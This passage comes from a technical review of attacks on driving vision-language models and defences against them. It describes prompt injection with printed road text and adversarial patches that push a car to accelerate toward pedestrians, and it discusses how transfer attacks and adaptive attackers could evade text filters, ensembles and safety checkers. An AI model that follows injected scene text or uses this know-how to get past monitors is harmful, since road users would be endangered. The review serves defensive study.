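These teams added text to all six camera views, but a single roadside poster cannot appear in all of them. The team that used phrases scored 59.30 with its full set and 41.17 with at most four phrases on the side cameras, using the same letter size. Each figure comes from one submission, and the score measures answers, not driving. The organisers recommend checking whether text in one view agrees with the other cameras, but the competition did not test defences.

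### Four filters, strict and loose

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack and some simple filters in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They printed instructions on ordinary objects such as paper bags, without knowing what the user would ask. In navigation tasks on a small camera-equipped vehicle, the attack succeeded between 80% and 98% of the time across six models. An attack counted as successful if the response contained a target word, so a response that mentioned the word only to reject it would also count.

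The four defences use either an added prompt or optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in an image:

- The strict prompt tells the model to ignore all text in the scene.
- The loose prompt tells it to ignore only text that is irrelevant to the task or potentially harmful.
- Strict OCR masks every piece of text it detects.
- Loose OCR masks only words on a fixed list.

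All four filters reduced the attack's success. The loose versions let more attacks through than the strict ones, and strict OCR gave the strongest protection. Ling and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness and usability, because strict masking also removes text that the task depends on. Loose masking keeps more of that text, but the attack can work without any of the listed words.

The evaluation measured only robustness, with no ordinary task scores for any of the four filters. The loss of usability is therefore untested, though the argument for it is convincing for cars. The strict prompt would cause the same loss if the model obeyed it, and it also relies on the model ranking one instruction above another, which is what the attack disrupts.

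Distance gives some protection. In a simulated city, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 84% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 5% of the image, but only 8% of the time at 3%. For a camera with a field of view of 60 by 36 degrees, a two-square-metre poster fills 5% of the image from about 7 metres away, and an 18-square-metre billboard does so from about 22 metres. A car at 50 km/h would reach the billboard in 1.6 seconds. Newer models may read smaller text, so these distances are not a safe limit.

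### Measuring the signs a car should obey

Chang and colleagues tested both helpful text that the system should act on and misleading text that it should ignore. Their defence divides the work between three agents. The first lists the instructions visible in the scene, the second decides whether to follow the user or the text, and the third makes the plan. The table shows how often the plan followed each kind of text, first without the defence and then with it.

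| Model | Helpful text followed (%) | Misleading text followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 → 99.0 | 8.0 → 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 → 97.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3 → 100.0 | 5.5 → 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 → 98.0 | 11.5 → 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 3.0 → 38.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Without the defence, GPT-5 scored perfectly on the attacks but acted on just 3.7% of the helpful text. A car that did the same would drive past a detour sign. Any test of a text filter for driving therefore needs genuine signs as well as false ones.

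The judging step is essential. When the first agent only listed the text, Gemini followed misleading instructions 36.0% of the time, up from 5.5%. Copying the text out may have made it look more like part of the prompt.

The results are promising, but the study's two main scenarios are photo editing and household robots. Its helpful texts include copyright notices and a warning that a microwave is out of use. These are probably easier to judge than a temporary road sign. The extra agents also add delay.

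*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) offers some support for keeping the text and telling the model where it came from. A separate model transcribed the text in the image, and the VLM received the transcript along with the image and the user's request. When the transcriber removed suspected instructions, attacks still succeeded 38%, 19% and 46% of the time on three VLMs. With a complete transcript and a "sandwich" prompt, which usually means repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, the rates were 21%, 6% and 5%. Transcription helped here but hurt Gemini in the other study, so how the prompt presents the transcript probably matters a great deal. None of these attacks was adaptive, and the tests did not involve driving.

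Another approach is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces text that might affect the answer with two unrelated texts and compares the results. It reports a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1% on benchmarks of misleading text. The harm could be much greater on the road, because replacing the digits on a speed-limit sign removes information the driving model needs. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) adjusts the parts of CLIP's encoder that respond most to lettering. This improves object classification under attack but could make a driving model worse at reading signs.

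### A text filter for smart glasses

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested a more selective filter, TaCo-Guard, on photographs taken with smart glasses. OCR first finds each piece of text. A language model with 7 billion parameters then scores how likely the text is to be a malicious instruction, from 0 to 1. TaCo-Guard blurs any text that scores above 0.7 and passes the image to the VLM.

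The tests covered 12 VLMs and six kinds of task. The two tasks closest to driving are giving directions near an exit sign and judging whether the way ahead is safe near stairs. The table lists attack success before and after filtering for five models, with averages over all 12.

| Model | Directions (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 100 → 11.5 | 100 → 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 76.9 → 7.6 | 100 → 11.5 |
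| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0 → 0 | 88.4 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 61.5 → 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 61.5 → 23.0 |
| Average of 12 models | 37 → 3 | 49 → 8 |

The reduction is large, but the samples seem small. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from 26 images. If so, Qwen3-VL's remaining 15.3% is four failures, and its true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 35%.

The scoring also did not count a wrong direction as a successful attack if the model's answer attributed the direction to text in the scene. A pedestrian might notice this explanation and be suspicious, but a car acting on the answer would still turn the wrong way.

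Li and colleagues say the filter has a limited effect on normal use because it blurs selectively, but they give no accuracy figures for unattacked scenes. A car would also have to run the OCR and the scoring model before its VLM could respond.

The scenes resemble driving in that the model has to recommend a movement while a sign contradicts what the camera shows. But the user is walking indoors and the text is close. Attack success on Qwen3-VL fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres. The wording also makes the text easier to filter. One example is an instruction to the assistant on how to answer if someone asks about the stairs, which would never appear on a genuine road sign. "PROCEED ONWARD", from the robotic vehicle test, sounds much more like a traffic instruction and might well score below 0.7.

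An adaptive attacker would look for wording that misleads the VLM but gets a low risk score. Li and colleagues chose texts based on their effect on undefended models, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. They also built a second defence, which compares the VLM's internal vectors for the original and blurred images and corrects those that differ most. It depends on TaCo-Guard's blurred image, so it can't correct for text that TaCo-Guard misses.

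### Telling a road sign from other text

The same words can appear on a genuine sign or a fake one, so a filter needs evidence about the sign beyond its wording. Most of the candidate rules come from earlier work on driver-assistance cameras, and nobody appears to have tested any of them as a text filter for a driving language model.

One rule is to accept a sign only if it appears on a map. This would expose a fake stop sign on a road that has none, but the car would also ignore temporary signs that had not yet been mapped, such as a "Road Closed" board on the day it went up. *MobilBye* (2019) suggests a shared database of signs that drivers keep up to date, and notes that it would need an internet connection and that false satellite positions could defeat it. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) notes that roadworks and new speed limits often change the signs,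 and that cars collecting map data can mistake billboards for signs. According to *Trust, but Verify* (2022), even people struggle to spot where a detailed map no longer matches the road.

Shape and depth are easier to check. With a depth sensor, the system can reject a sign projected onto a wall or printed in an advertisement. However, *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of advertisements that driver-assistance systems mistake for signs, warns that an attacker could build a solid counterfeit. These checks also don't detect text stuck onto a real sign.

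A digital signature would be harder to forge. *MobilBye* proposes printing a code on each sign with its type, coordinates and a signature, so a copy placed elsewhere would show the wrong location. Road authorities would have to refit every sign before cars could safely ignore the unsigned ones. Even then, Burbano and colleagues object that authentication assumes a closed group of trusted senders, which public streets don't have. A road worker's handwritten board may carry the most important instruction in the scene. An independent sign reader, covered in the next section, has a similar gap because it can confirm only standard signs.

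Another option is to limit how text in the scene can affect the vehicle. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that classifying text as malicious or harmless is not enough, because the system must also determine which of a robot's actions and safety rules the text is allowed to affect. In a car, unverified text might be allowed to make the vehicle slow down or stop, but never to make a movement it would otherwise reject. That rule would have kept the robotic vehicle from driving into the one in front, but it would also let anyone with a convincing "Road Closed" poster stop traffic.

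## A second model alongside the existing perception system

A text filter still leaves one model to interpret each sign. A carmaker could instead run a second model on the same scene and compare the two answers. For example, a small network trained on traffic signs could check the VLM's reading of standard signs. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) proposes the reverse, where the car keeps its conventional networks and adds a VLM as the second model.

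### Why the two models must fail on different inputs

A second model helps only when it is right about an input that misleads the other. Averaging noisy copies through one model can't provide this, because every copy passes through the same parameters. If models A and B fail independently, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, they fail together with probability $p_A\,p_B$. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the probability can lie anywhere in this range:

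$$\max(0,\; p_A+p_B-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \min(p_A,\, p_B)$$

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports simulator tests of driving VLMs. With no attack, Dolphins recommended an unsafe action in 3.8% of frames and LeapVAD did so in 6.3%. If these errors were independent, both models would be wrong in 0.24% of frames, or about one in 420.

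A month later, the same group described a patch made for LeapVAD that misled LeapVAD 71.7% of the time and Dolphins 65.2% of the time (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*). If these rates apply to the same frames, both models are wrong in between 36.9% and 65.2% of them. Even the lower figure is about 150 times the rate for independent errors. The second model's value therefore depends on how well attacks transfer, and its accuracy on ordinary roads is little evidence of that.

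### Vision-language models trained for perception

MohajerAnsari and colleagues fine-tuned six general-purpose VLMs, including versions of LLaVA, Qwen-VL and NVILA, for three tasks: naming German traffic signs, choosing a steering direction (left, right or straight ahead), and detecting a car and drawing a box around it. The sign images are real photographs, and the others come from CARLA, an open driving simulator.

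Without this training, the models named at most 31% of the signs correctly and chose the right steering direction at most 51% of the time.

In the separate version, each task has its own copy of the VLM. In the shared version, one VLM handles all three, and the program joins the images and questions into a single input. The team then tested both versions on three physical attacks that none of the models had seen in training:

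- The shadow attack, from *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), searches for the shape and darkness of a shadow that makes a network misread a sign.
- The Dirty Road Patch attack puts a pattern that looks like dirt on the road to make a lane-centring system steer wrongly.
- *RAUCA* (2024) covers a car in camouflage designed to hide it from vehicle detectors.

The table shows accuracy before and under attack. The VLM figures are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

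| Task | Conventional network (%) | Separate VLMs (%) | Shared VLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | YOLOv5: 94.9 → 55.8; ViT-small: 96.2 → 23.1 | 95.2 → 82.5 | 96.0 → 84.8 |
| Steering direction | CLRerNet: 90.9 → 50.5 | 95.3 → 87.5 | 94.4 → 86.3 |
| Vehicles | YOLOv5 detector: about 96 → 62.3 | 95.2 → 89.7 | 94.5 → 88.9 |

The paper's main result is that conventional networks lose 33 to 74 percentage points of accuracy under attack, while the VLMs lose under 8 on average. The averages in the table give slightly larger losses for the VLMs, 8.7 points for the separate version and 8.3 for the shared one. Accuracy falls most on sign reading, by 12.7 points for the separate models.

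An inconsistency in NVILA's reported accuracy on attacked signs may explain the difference. It is given as about 98% in the paper's introduction, but as 86.0% for the separate version and 91.1% for the shared one in the results table. With the 98% figure, the average loss for the separate models would be about 8 points.

The steering task is also easier than real lane centring because it has only three possible answers. A model can ignore small steering errors and still score well by answering "straight", but a small, steady error can make a real car drift out of its lane.

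### The comparison with adversarial training

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also compared the VLMs with adversarially trained sign classifiers. Adversarial training raised YOLOv5's accuracy on shadowed signs from 56% to 69%, but lowered its accuracy on clean signs from 95% to 74%. For the vision transformer ViT-small, accuracy rose from 23% to 60% on shadowed signs and fell from 96% to 68% on clean ones. The same training changed the accuracy of NVILA and Qwen-VL by no more than three points.

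The comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is ineffective for this task. Adversarially trained YOLOv5 lost more performance on clean signs than it gained under attack, but its training didn't include the shadow attack, and hardened models mainly resist attacks like those they trained on. The paper doesn't describe the attack used in training or its limits. A sign classifier trained on adversarial shadows might do much better against them.

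### Is the robustness inherent?

The claim that VLMs are inherently robust depends on which models the attacks were made to mislead. The paper doesn't say which network its attack images were optimised against, but the targets it lists from the original attack papers are all conventional models. The shadow attack cut a convolutional sign classifier to 1.77% accuracy, the road patch cut the lane-centring network in the driver-assistance software OpenPilot to 2.50%, and the camouflage cut the object detector YOLOv3 to 2.52%.

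In a follow-up, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) generated shadows and other attacks against two fixed convolutional networks and reused the images unchanged on every model. The 2025 study is less explicit, but it probably did the same with its shadows, and it mentions no search against a VLM for any of the three attacks. Its results therefore show that attacks made for conventional networks transfer poorly to VLMs, but not how a VLM would do against an attacker who targets it.

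Poor transfer isn't the whole explanation, because YOLOv5 and ViT-small were probably also tested on transferred shadows and did much worse than the VLMs. The VLMs' vision encoders were trained on far larger and more varied image sets, which probably include many objects in partial shade. That would help with ordinary shadows as well as adversarial ones.

The conventional classifiers in the 2025 study may also have been unusually weak. In the follow-up, a larger vision transformer with no defence scored 68.1% on shadowed German signs, and another transformer, Swin-T, scored 71.1%. The separate VLMs averaged 82.5% in the 2025 study. If the two studies' shadows are equally hard, the VLMs lead a good conventional classifier by about 11 points, compared with 27 for YOLOv5 and 59 for ViT-small.

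The follow-up also describes LAMDA, a training method that provides part of the benefit with only the ordinary classifier running in the car. A VLM writes descriptions of each sign, and a frozen text encoder converts them into vectors. During training, one loss pulls each image's vector towards the vector for the correct sign's description, much as TeCoA does, but using only clean images. A second loss uses similarities between sign names as softer training targets. Accuracy on shadowed German signs rose from 68.1% to 76.3% for the larger transformer and from 61.4% to 73.9% for a small convolutional network. These tests also used fixed attack images, so the gains were measured only against an attacker who doesn't know about the training.

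The missing test of the VLMs is a search for a shadow that misleads them. Fernandez and colleagues' patch search takes about 6,000 queries, and NVILA answers in 80 milliseconds, so a search of that length against NVILA would take about eight minutes of computing time.

### Patches made for driving models

In the March 2026 study, Fernandez and colleagues did attack VLMs directly, testing three camera-only driving models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in CARLA. In one scenario, the patch is on a bus shelter, and the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing. In the other, the patch is on a billboard, and the car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier.

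The black-box search tries random changes to the patch in opposite pairs and adjusts the patch towards those that bring the model's answer closer in meaning to a target sentence. At the crosswalk, the target tells the driver to accelerate because the road is clear. On the highway, it tells the driver to turn right, which would send the car into the barrier.

The table gives the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action and the share in which its description mentioned the pedestrian.

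| Model | No patch (%) | Crosswalk patch (%) | Highway patch (%) | Pedestrian mentioned, before → with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 92.3 → 21.2 |
| OmniDrive | 5.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 89.7 → 34.8 |
| LeapVAD | 6.3 | 68.4 | 81.7 | 94.6 → 48.2 |

These results are hard to reconcile with inherent robustness. A patch beside the road misled Dolphins, which, like the LLaVA models in the 2025 study, uses CLIP's large vision encoder. The LLaVA models might resist somewhat better because their tasks and fine-tuning differ, but the 2025 study doesn't show that they would.

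The errors also persisted across frames. The longest run of unsafe answers averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scenario, with half a second between frames, so requiring three or even five frames to agree would not stop the attack.

The figures cover recommendations, not crashes, and a car with all its systems running might still have braked. The study also compares the adversarial patch only against having no patch. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, patches of random colours also caused many failures, so any bright, unfamiliar pattern might produce part of the effect here. Testing a random-colour patch would show how much of the effect depends on the adversarial design.

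### How well the patches transfer

An ensemble of driving VLMs would still help if each model needed its own patch. The April study by Fernandez and colleagues tested this by showing each model the patches made for the other two. The table gives the patches' success rates at the crosswalk.

| Patch made for | On Dolphins (%) | On OmniDrive (%) | On LeapVAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
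| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Transferred patches succeeded 58% to 72% of the time at the crosswalk and 62% to 74% on the highway. These rates are far above the 4% average that Deng and colleagues found for transfer between steering networks. A single patch optimised against all three models succeeded 64% to 70% of the time.

The team's argument that OmniDrive's different encoder, EVA-CLIP, partly isolates it from attacks seems to depend on an arithmetic error. They define the transfer rate as a patch's success on the new model divided by its success on the model it was made for. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, that is 72.1 divided by 71.7, or 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85. With the corrected figure, OmniDrive has the highest average incoming transfer rate of the three models.

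The test also covers only a narrow kind of diversity, since all three models use only a camera and have encoders trained to match images with text. The results are good evidence against relying on an ensemble of similar VLMs, but they provide much less evidence about pairing a VLM with a conventional network or with lidar.

The exact rates are uncertain because each combination had only five simulated drives of 8 to 12 frames. The reported rates also differ between studies. For OmniDrive at the crosswalk, the March study reports 71.8% and the April study reports 84.4%, apparently with the same setup and with no explanation for the difference.

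Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (October 2026) found that a different kind of attack also transfers between models. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, they used two freely available models to add noise to driving videos, then showed the videos to three others. Across two driving datasets, the attack succeeded on 71% and 83% of videos for Video-LLaVA, 84.2% and 96.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 46.2% and 47.1% for Dolphins, the only one of the three built for driving.

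An attack counted as a success if the model's description of the video shared less than half its words with the original description. A harmless rewording could pass that test, and the study gives no success rate for random noise. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training on driving scenes made Dolphins more resistant. Alternatively, Dolphins may describe most scenes in similar phrases, which would keep the overlap high even when the meaning changes. These rates, like those for other digital noise, don't apply to a roadside attacker.

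Attacks can transfer even better between closely related models. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch developed on one robot-arm model that cut a related model's success rate in simulation from 98.25% to 5.75%. Models in an ensemble could share weaknesses in the same way if they were all fine-tuned from the same base model.

### An ensemble that was tested

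The April study also combined the answers of several driving VLMs. This lowered the attack's success rate by 12.7 percentage points for Dolphins, 8.3 for OmniDrive and 15.2 for LeapVAD, but 58% to 64% of attacks still succeeded. The paper doesn't explain how it combined the answers. It is also unclear what the ensemble was compared with, because the reported range doesn't match either set of rates in the paper. Subtracting the reductions from the rates for patches made for each model gives 57% to 76%, and doing the same for the single patch made for all three gives 48% to 62%.

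The combining rule matters a great deal. Suppose three models vote and fail independently with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. The majority is wrong with probability

$$ab + ac + bc - 2abc$$

Given the models' error rates in scenes without a patch, a vote among the three models would be wrong 0.7% of the time, much less often than any of them alone. Given their error rates with the LeapVAD patch at the crosswalk, the vote would be wrong 78% of the time, more often than any of them alone. Voting makes the usual outcome more likely, so it helps when each model is usually right and does harm when each is usually wrong.

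A stricter rule would let the car proceed only if all three models agree that it is safe. Under the same assumptions, the patch would then succeed 34% of the time. The car would also brake whenever any one model wrongly detected a danger, and the study doesn't report how often that happens.

### What the car does when the models disagree

MohajerAnsari and colleagues present their parallel design only as a diagram. The VLM runs beside the perception system, and both send their outputs to planning and control. The paper gives no rule for choosing between the two outputs and reports no closed-loop test, so it doesn't show whether the combination would prevent a crash.

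Disagreements would be common, even on unaltered signs. YOLOv5 is wrong on 5.1% of these and the separate NVILA model on 1.0%, so the two would disagree on about 4% to 6%, depending on how much their errors overlap. On shadowed signs, they would disagree at least 30% of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning of this attack, though it doesn't show which model is right.

For some tasks, the car can act on the more cautious of the two models' answers. It can follow the lower of two speed limits, or brake if either model detects a pedestrian. An attacker must then mislead both models to cause a collision, but only one to stop traffic. When one model steers left and the other straight ahead, neither answer is more cautious. The car could slow down and hold its path, but it would need other evidence to decide where to go.

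Lidar could provide some of that evidence. A flat patch on a bus shelter doesn't affect the laser pulses that a pedestrian reflects, so lidar should still detect the person missing from Dolphins' output. It can't read a sign's colours, however, and some attacks target both sensors. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cite *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which studies physical attacks on perception systems that combine the two.

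Waymo's decoder, described at the start, learns how much weight to give the fused sensors and the VLM instead of taking an explicit vote. Ordinary training data would contain few cases in which an attacker has misled the VLM, so the decoder may not have learned to discount it when that happens. The April study can't show whether it has, because the study's ensemble used only cameras.

### Memory and delay

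The shared version needs about a third of the storage of three separate models. Single models range from 6.0 GB for MobileVLM to 26.2 GB for the largest LLaVA. For NVILA, sharing cuts storage from about 46 GB to 15.2 GB, with similar accuracy. However, one altered image region could disturb all three answers at once, since they come from the same pass through the model. Separate copies reduce this risk only partly, because they start from the same pretrained parameters.

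Speed varies much more between models. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics card, while NVILA took 80, which is under the 100 milliseconds that MohajerAnsari and colleagues give as a typical target. They also tried storing LLaVA's parameters with fewer bits, which usually saves memory, but each answer then took longer: 2.2 seconds with 8 bits per parameter and 11.7 seconds with 4. None of these times was measured on a computer fitted in a car.

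A slow second model's output is also harder to compare with the first model's. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 12 metres while LLaVA-7B processes an image, so the software has to match LLaVA-7B's output with the conventional network's output for the same earlier frame. By then, the car may already have acted on the conventional network's output.

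## Checking the decision instead of the input

When two models disagree about a scene, the car still has to choose a manoeuvre. A decision check tests that manoeuvre against safety rules and blocks or corrects it if it breaks one. The check is meant to work even when an attacker has misled the driving model. Accelerating towards a cyclist is wrong whatever caused it, so the check doesn't have to identify the attack, whereas plausibility checks have to detect false data before the model uses it.

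### Traffic rules as logic

*SafeAuto* (2025) turns rules from the California Driver Handbook into logical formulas. One formula requires a car at a stop sign to stop, or to slow down without pulling over. Each formula has a weight, which leaves room for exceptions.

*GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to hazards that develop over several moments. Its safeguard, GuardAD, works alongside an unmodified driving VLM. Perception software finds road users in the front camera image, and GuardAD describes the scene with true-or-false statements about the car's intended action, signs and lights, whether a road user is in a given region, and how that road user is moving.

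In one of the paper's scenes, a cyclist approaches in front of the car. The matching rule is

$$\text{BicycleApproaching}(cyclist) \Rightarrow \text{Decelerate}(car) \lor \text{Stop}(car)$$

where $\lor$ means "or". Once the perception software reports the approaching cyclist, GuardAD adds "slow down or stop" to $Z_t$, the set of constraints active at step $t$.

It then estimates a refined set, $\hat Z_t$, from the constraints of the previous four steps:

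$$p(\hat Z_t \mid Z_{t-4},\dots,Z_{t-1}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k\Big)$$

Here $f_k$ counts how often the recent constraints and the candidate set satisfy temporal rule $k$, and $w_k$ is the rule's weight. As an invented example, suppose that every constraint's sum starts at −1.5 and that each earlier step with an approaching cyclist adds 1 to the sum for "slow down or stop". If the cyclist was approaching in three of the four earlier steps, the sum is 1.5 and the constraint has a probability of 82%. With one such step, the sum is −0.5 and the probability is 38%.

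This memory reduces the effect of a detection error in a single frame. It helps less against patches like those of Fernandez and colleagues, which misled driving models for several frames in a row. The published formula also leaves out the current step, so if the software follows it exactly, a pedestrian who steps into the road now does not affect $\hat Z_t$ until the next step.

Suppose the driving model proposes to keep its speed. That action is neither slowing down nor stopping, so GuardAD detects a violation. GPT-4o describes the broken constraint in words, GuardAD adds the description to the prompt, and the driving model answers again. The method as described doesn't check the second answer, so an unsafe one could still reach the controls.

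### Accident rates with and without an attack

Zhang and colleagues tested GuardAD on VRU-Accident, a collection of accident cases. No car carried out the actions, so the accident rate is GPT-4o's estimate of the share of cases that would end in an accident given the driving model's output. Two of the safeguards in the comparison, RoboFactory and Code-as-Monitor, come from robotics research.

The team ran the attacks only on DriveLM. CoA began as a multi-turn text attack on language models, ADvLM is a visual attack on driving VLMs, and CAD is the attack behind the benchmark used for NutVLM. The table gives accident rates as percentages.

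| Safeguard | Dolphins, no attack | DriveLM, no attack | DriveLM, CoA | DriveLM, ADvLM | DriveLM, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.33 | 64.13 | 83.13 | 81.13 | 82.13 |
| RoboFactory | 86.49 | 59.00 | 78.00 | 77.00 | 77.00 |
| Code-as-Monitor | 85.92 | 62.70 | 77.70 | 79.70 | 77.70 |
| SafeAuto | 67.17 | 56.14 | 74.14 | 73.14 | 70.14 |
| GuardAD | 32.50 | 35.61 | 50.61 | 50.61 | 52.61 |

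GuardAD has the lowest rate in every column. GPT-4o judges the outcomes and also writes GuardAD's corrections, which could bias the results in GuardAD's favour. But with a second judge, Qwen-3, the rates without an attack also fell sharply, from 92.35% to 41.44% for Dolphins and from 81.28% to 32.80% for DriveLM.

The paper reports that GuardAD lowers the accident rate under attack by an average of 23.14 percentage points, but this number seems to be a mistake. The three reductions are 32.52, 30.52 and 29.52 points, which average 30.85. Dividing their sum by four instead of three gives 23.14. The relative reduction is about 38%.

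Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents still increase under attack with GuardAD switched on, and they call for stronger defences. The attacks add 15 to 17 points with GuardAD and 17 to 19 points without it, so GuardAD prevents very little of the added harm. Most of its benefit under attack comes from the 28.52-point improvement it already makes on unaltered scenes.

All fifteen attacked rates differ from the matching clean rate by a whole number of points, even though the rates have two decimal places. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern. The attacked rates may come from adding rounded increases to the clean rates, and they need to be explained or reproduced before anyone relies on them.

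All three attacks are older than GuardAD, so unless the team modified them, the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the safeguard. An adaptive attacker would try to mislead the perception software as well as the driving model.

In closed-loop simulation without an attack, GuardAD raised the share of routes that DriveLM completed successfully from 8.46% to 12.32%. The 45.60% improvement reported in the paper is relative, and the car still failed on almost nine in ten routes.

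### Seconds for a decision that may allow two

DriveLM takes an average of 1.77 seconds per answer with GuardAD and 1.36 seconds without it. Dolphins takes 3.54 seconds with GuardAD and 2.75 seconds without it. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in 1.77 seconds and 49 metres in 3.54 seconds. The driving models account for most of this delay.

The averages probably understate the delay when GuardAD corrects an action, because a correction needs a second answer from the driving model. Two DriveLM answers take about 2.7 seconds, and GPT-4o needs more time to write the added prompt. The Dolphins average is also hard to reconcile with the accident results. GuardAD lowered Dolphins' accident rate by 57 percentage points, so it presumably needed a second answer in at least 57% of cases. If second answers took as long as first ones, the average would be at least 4.3 seconds.

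In another of the team's tests, an experienced driver operated a real vehicle connected to a simulator, and a simulated pedestrian ran into the lane. The team later gave the recorded scenes to DriveLM and counted a collision if there was no stop command in the 2.5 seconds before impact. The human driver collided in 35% of 20 trials, DriveLM in 65%, and DriveLM with GuardAD in 40%.

DriveLM's two results differ by five trials, which could be chance. The test also seems to accept a stop command at any point in the window. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7.5 m/s² needs almost 1.9 seconds to stop, so a command in the last second would soften the impact but not prevent it. A correction that takes 2.7 seconds would come after the window had closed.

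### When the checker sees the same false scene

GuardAD's main weakness is that its facts and the driving model's answer both depend on the camera. If an attack misleads only the driving model, the perception software still reports the cyclist and the rule applies. If the attack hides the cyclist from both, no rule applies, and GuardAD accepts a decision to accelerate. Conversely, a false red light would activate a real traffic rule, and GuardAD would instruct the driving model to stop, as the attacker intended.

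Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors can pass through to the final action, and their analysis of DriveLM's failures on unaltered scenes is consistent with this. GuardAD cut failures caused by the sudden appearance or movement of other road users from 1,316 to 451, but a mixed category that includes mistakes in turning the image into true-or-false statements fell only from 2,400 to 1,685. That category makes up 47% of the remaining failures.

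Other recent checkers have a similar dependence. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a VLM that judges a planned path drawn on the front camera image. The user sets the highest acceptable probability of missing an unsafe path. Staying within such a limit usually depends on new images resembling the ones used to calibrate the monitor, and an attacker can deliberately make them differ.

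A checker can also compare the path with the model's own stated reasons. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, 43 of which described the scene wrongly. Where the reasons were reliable, 27% of the paths that contradicted them were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, although false alarms were common. The check can't detect an attack that makes the model describe the road wrongly and choose a path that fits that description.

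### A checker with its own lidar

An independent range sensor removes much of this shared error. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety layer that detects obstacles from lidar using fixed geometric rules, with no neural network. The layer doesn't need to identify what an obstacle is to detect it, and it brakes if the driving software misses one in the car's path.

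The geometric method has a known detection limit. Within its stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge ax + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the method's settings. Together with the car's braking power, this gives a maximum safe speed. For the back of a saloon car, the team calculated 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h.

The layer was tested in simulation by deleting obstacles from the driving software's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment. On 16 scenes of real Waymo recordings, the method missed none of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. Detection took 7 milliseconds on average and 38 at worst, far less than GuardAD needs.

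Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, show mathematically why the separation matters. Suppose that a faulty shared processing step feeds both the driving model's obstacle detector and the safety layer, and the driving model misses an obstacle. The probability of an unsafe action is then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = f_1 f_3$$

where $f_1$ is the probability that the missed obstacle leads to an unsafe action, and $f_3$ is the probability that the shared fault also reaches the safety layer. Without the shared step, the probability is zero under the paper's assumptions. If $f_1$ is 0.9 and $f_3$ is 0.5, it is 45%.

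They also tested a driving model that failed to detect an obstacle in its lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. They created the fault by replaying controls recorded on an empty road. This resembles the result of a successful attack on the driving model, but it doesn't test an attack on the safety layer. They assumed that all sensors work correctly and that obstacles don't move, so the guarantee doesn't hold for an attacker who also deceives the lidar or for a pedestrian crossing the road.

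Detecting an obstacle doesn't ensure a safe decision about it either. The 2022 design releases the brakes once the driving software has detected the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. That design would not have helped in the robotic vehicle test, where GPT-4o recognised the risk of a collision but trusted a printed sign. Checking the manoeuvre itself against lidar distances could stop such a decision. However, *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that checks on distance and speed are not designed to detect errors such as a misread direction.

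### The price of stopping too often

A car that never moves passes every collision check, so a decision check also needs a measure of how often the car completes its journey. One version of GuardAD responds to any violation with a fixed cautious action, such as stopping. With this version, DriveLM's accident rate falls to 28.74%, lower than with normal GuardAD. But its task score, a GPT-4o grade for its answers, also falls, from 42.42 with no safeguard to 38.16, while normal GuardAD raises it to 52.21.

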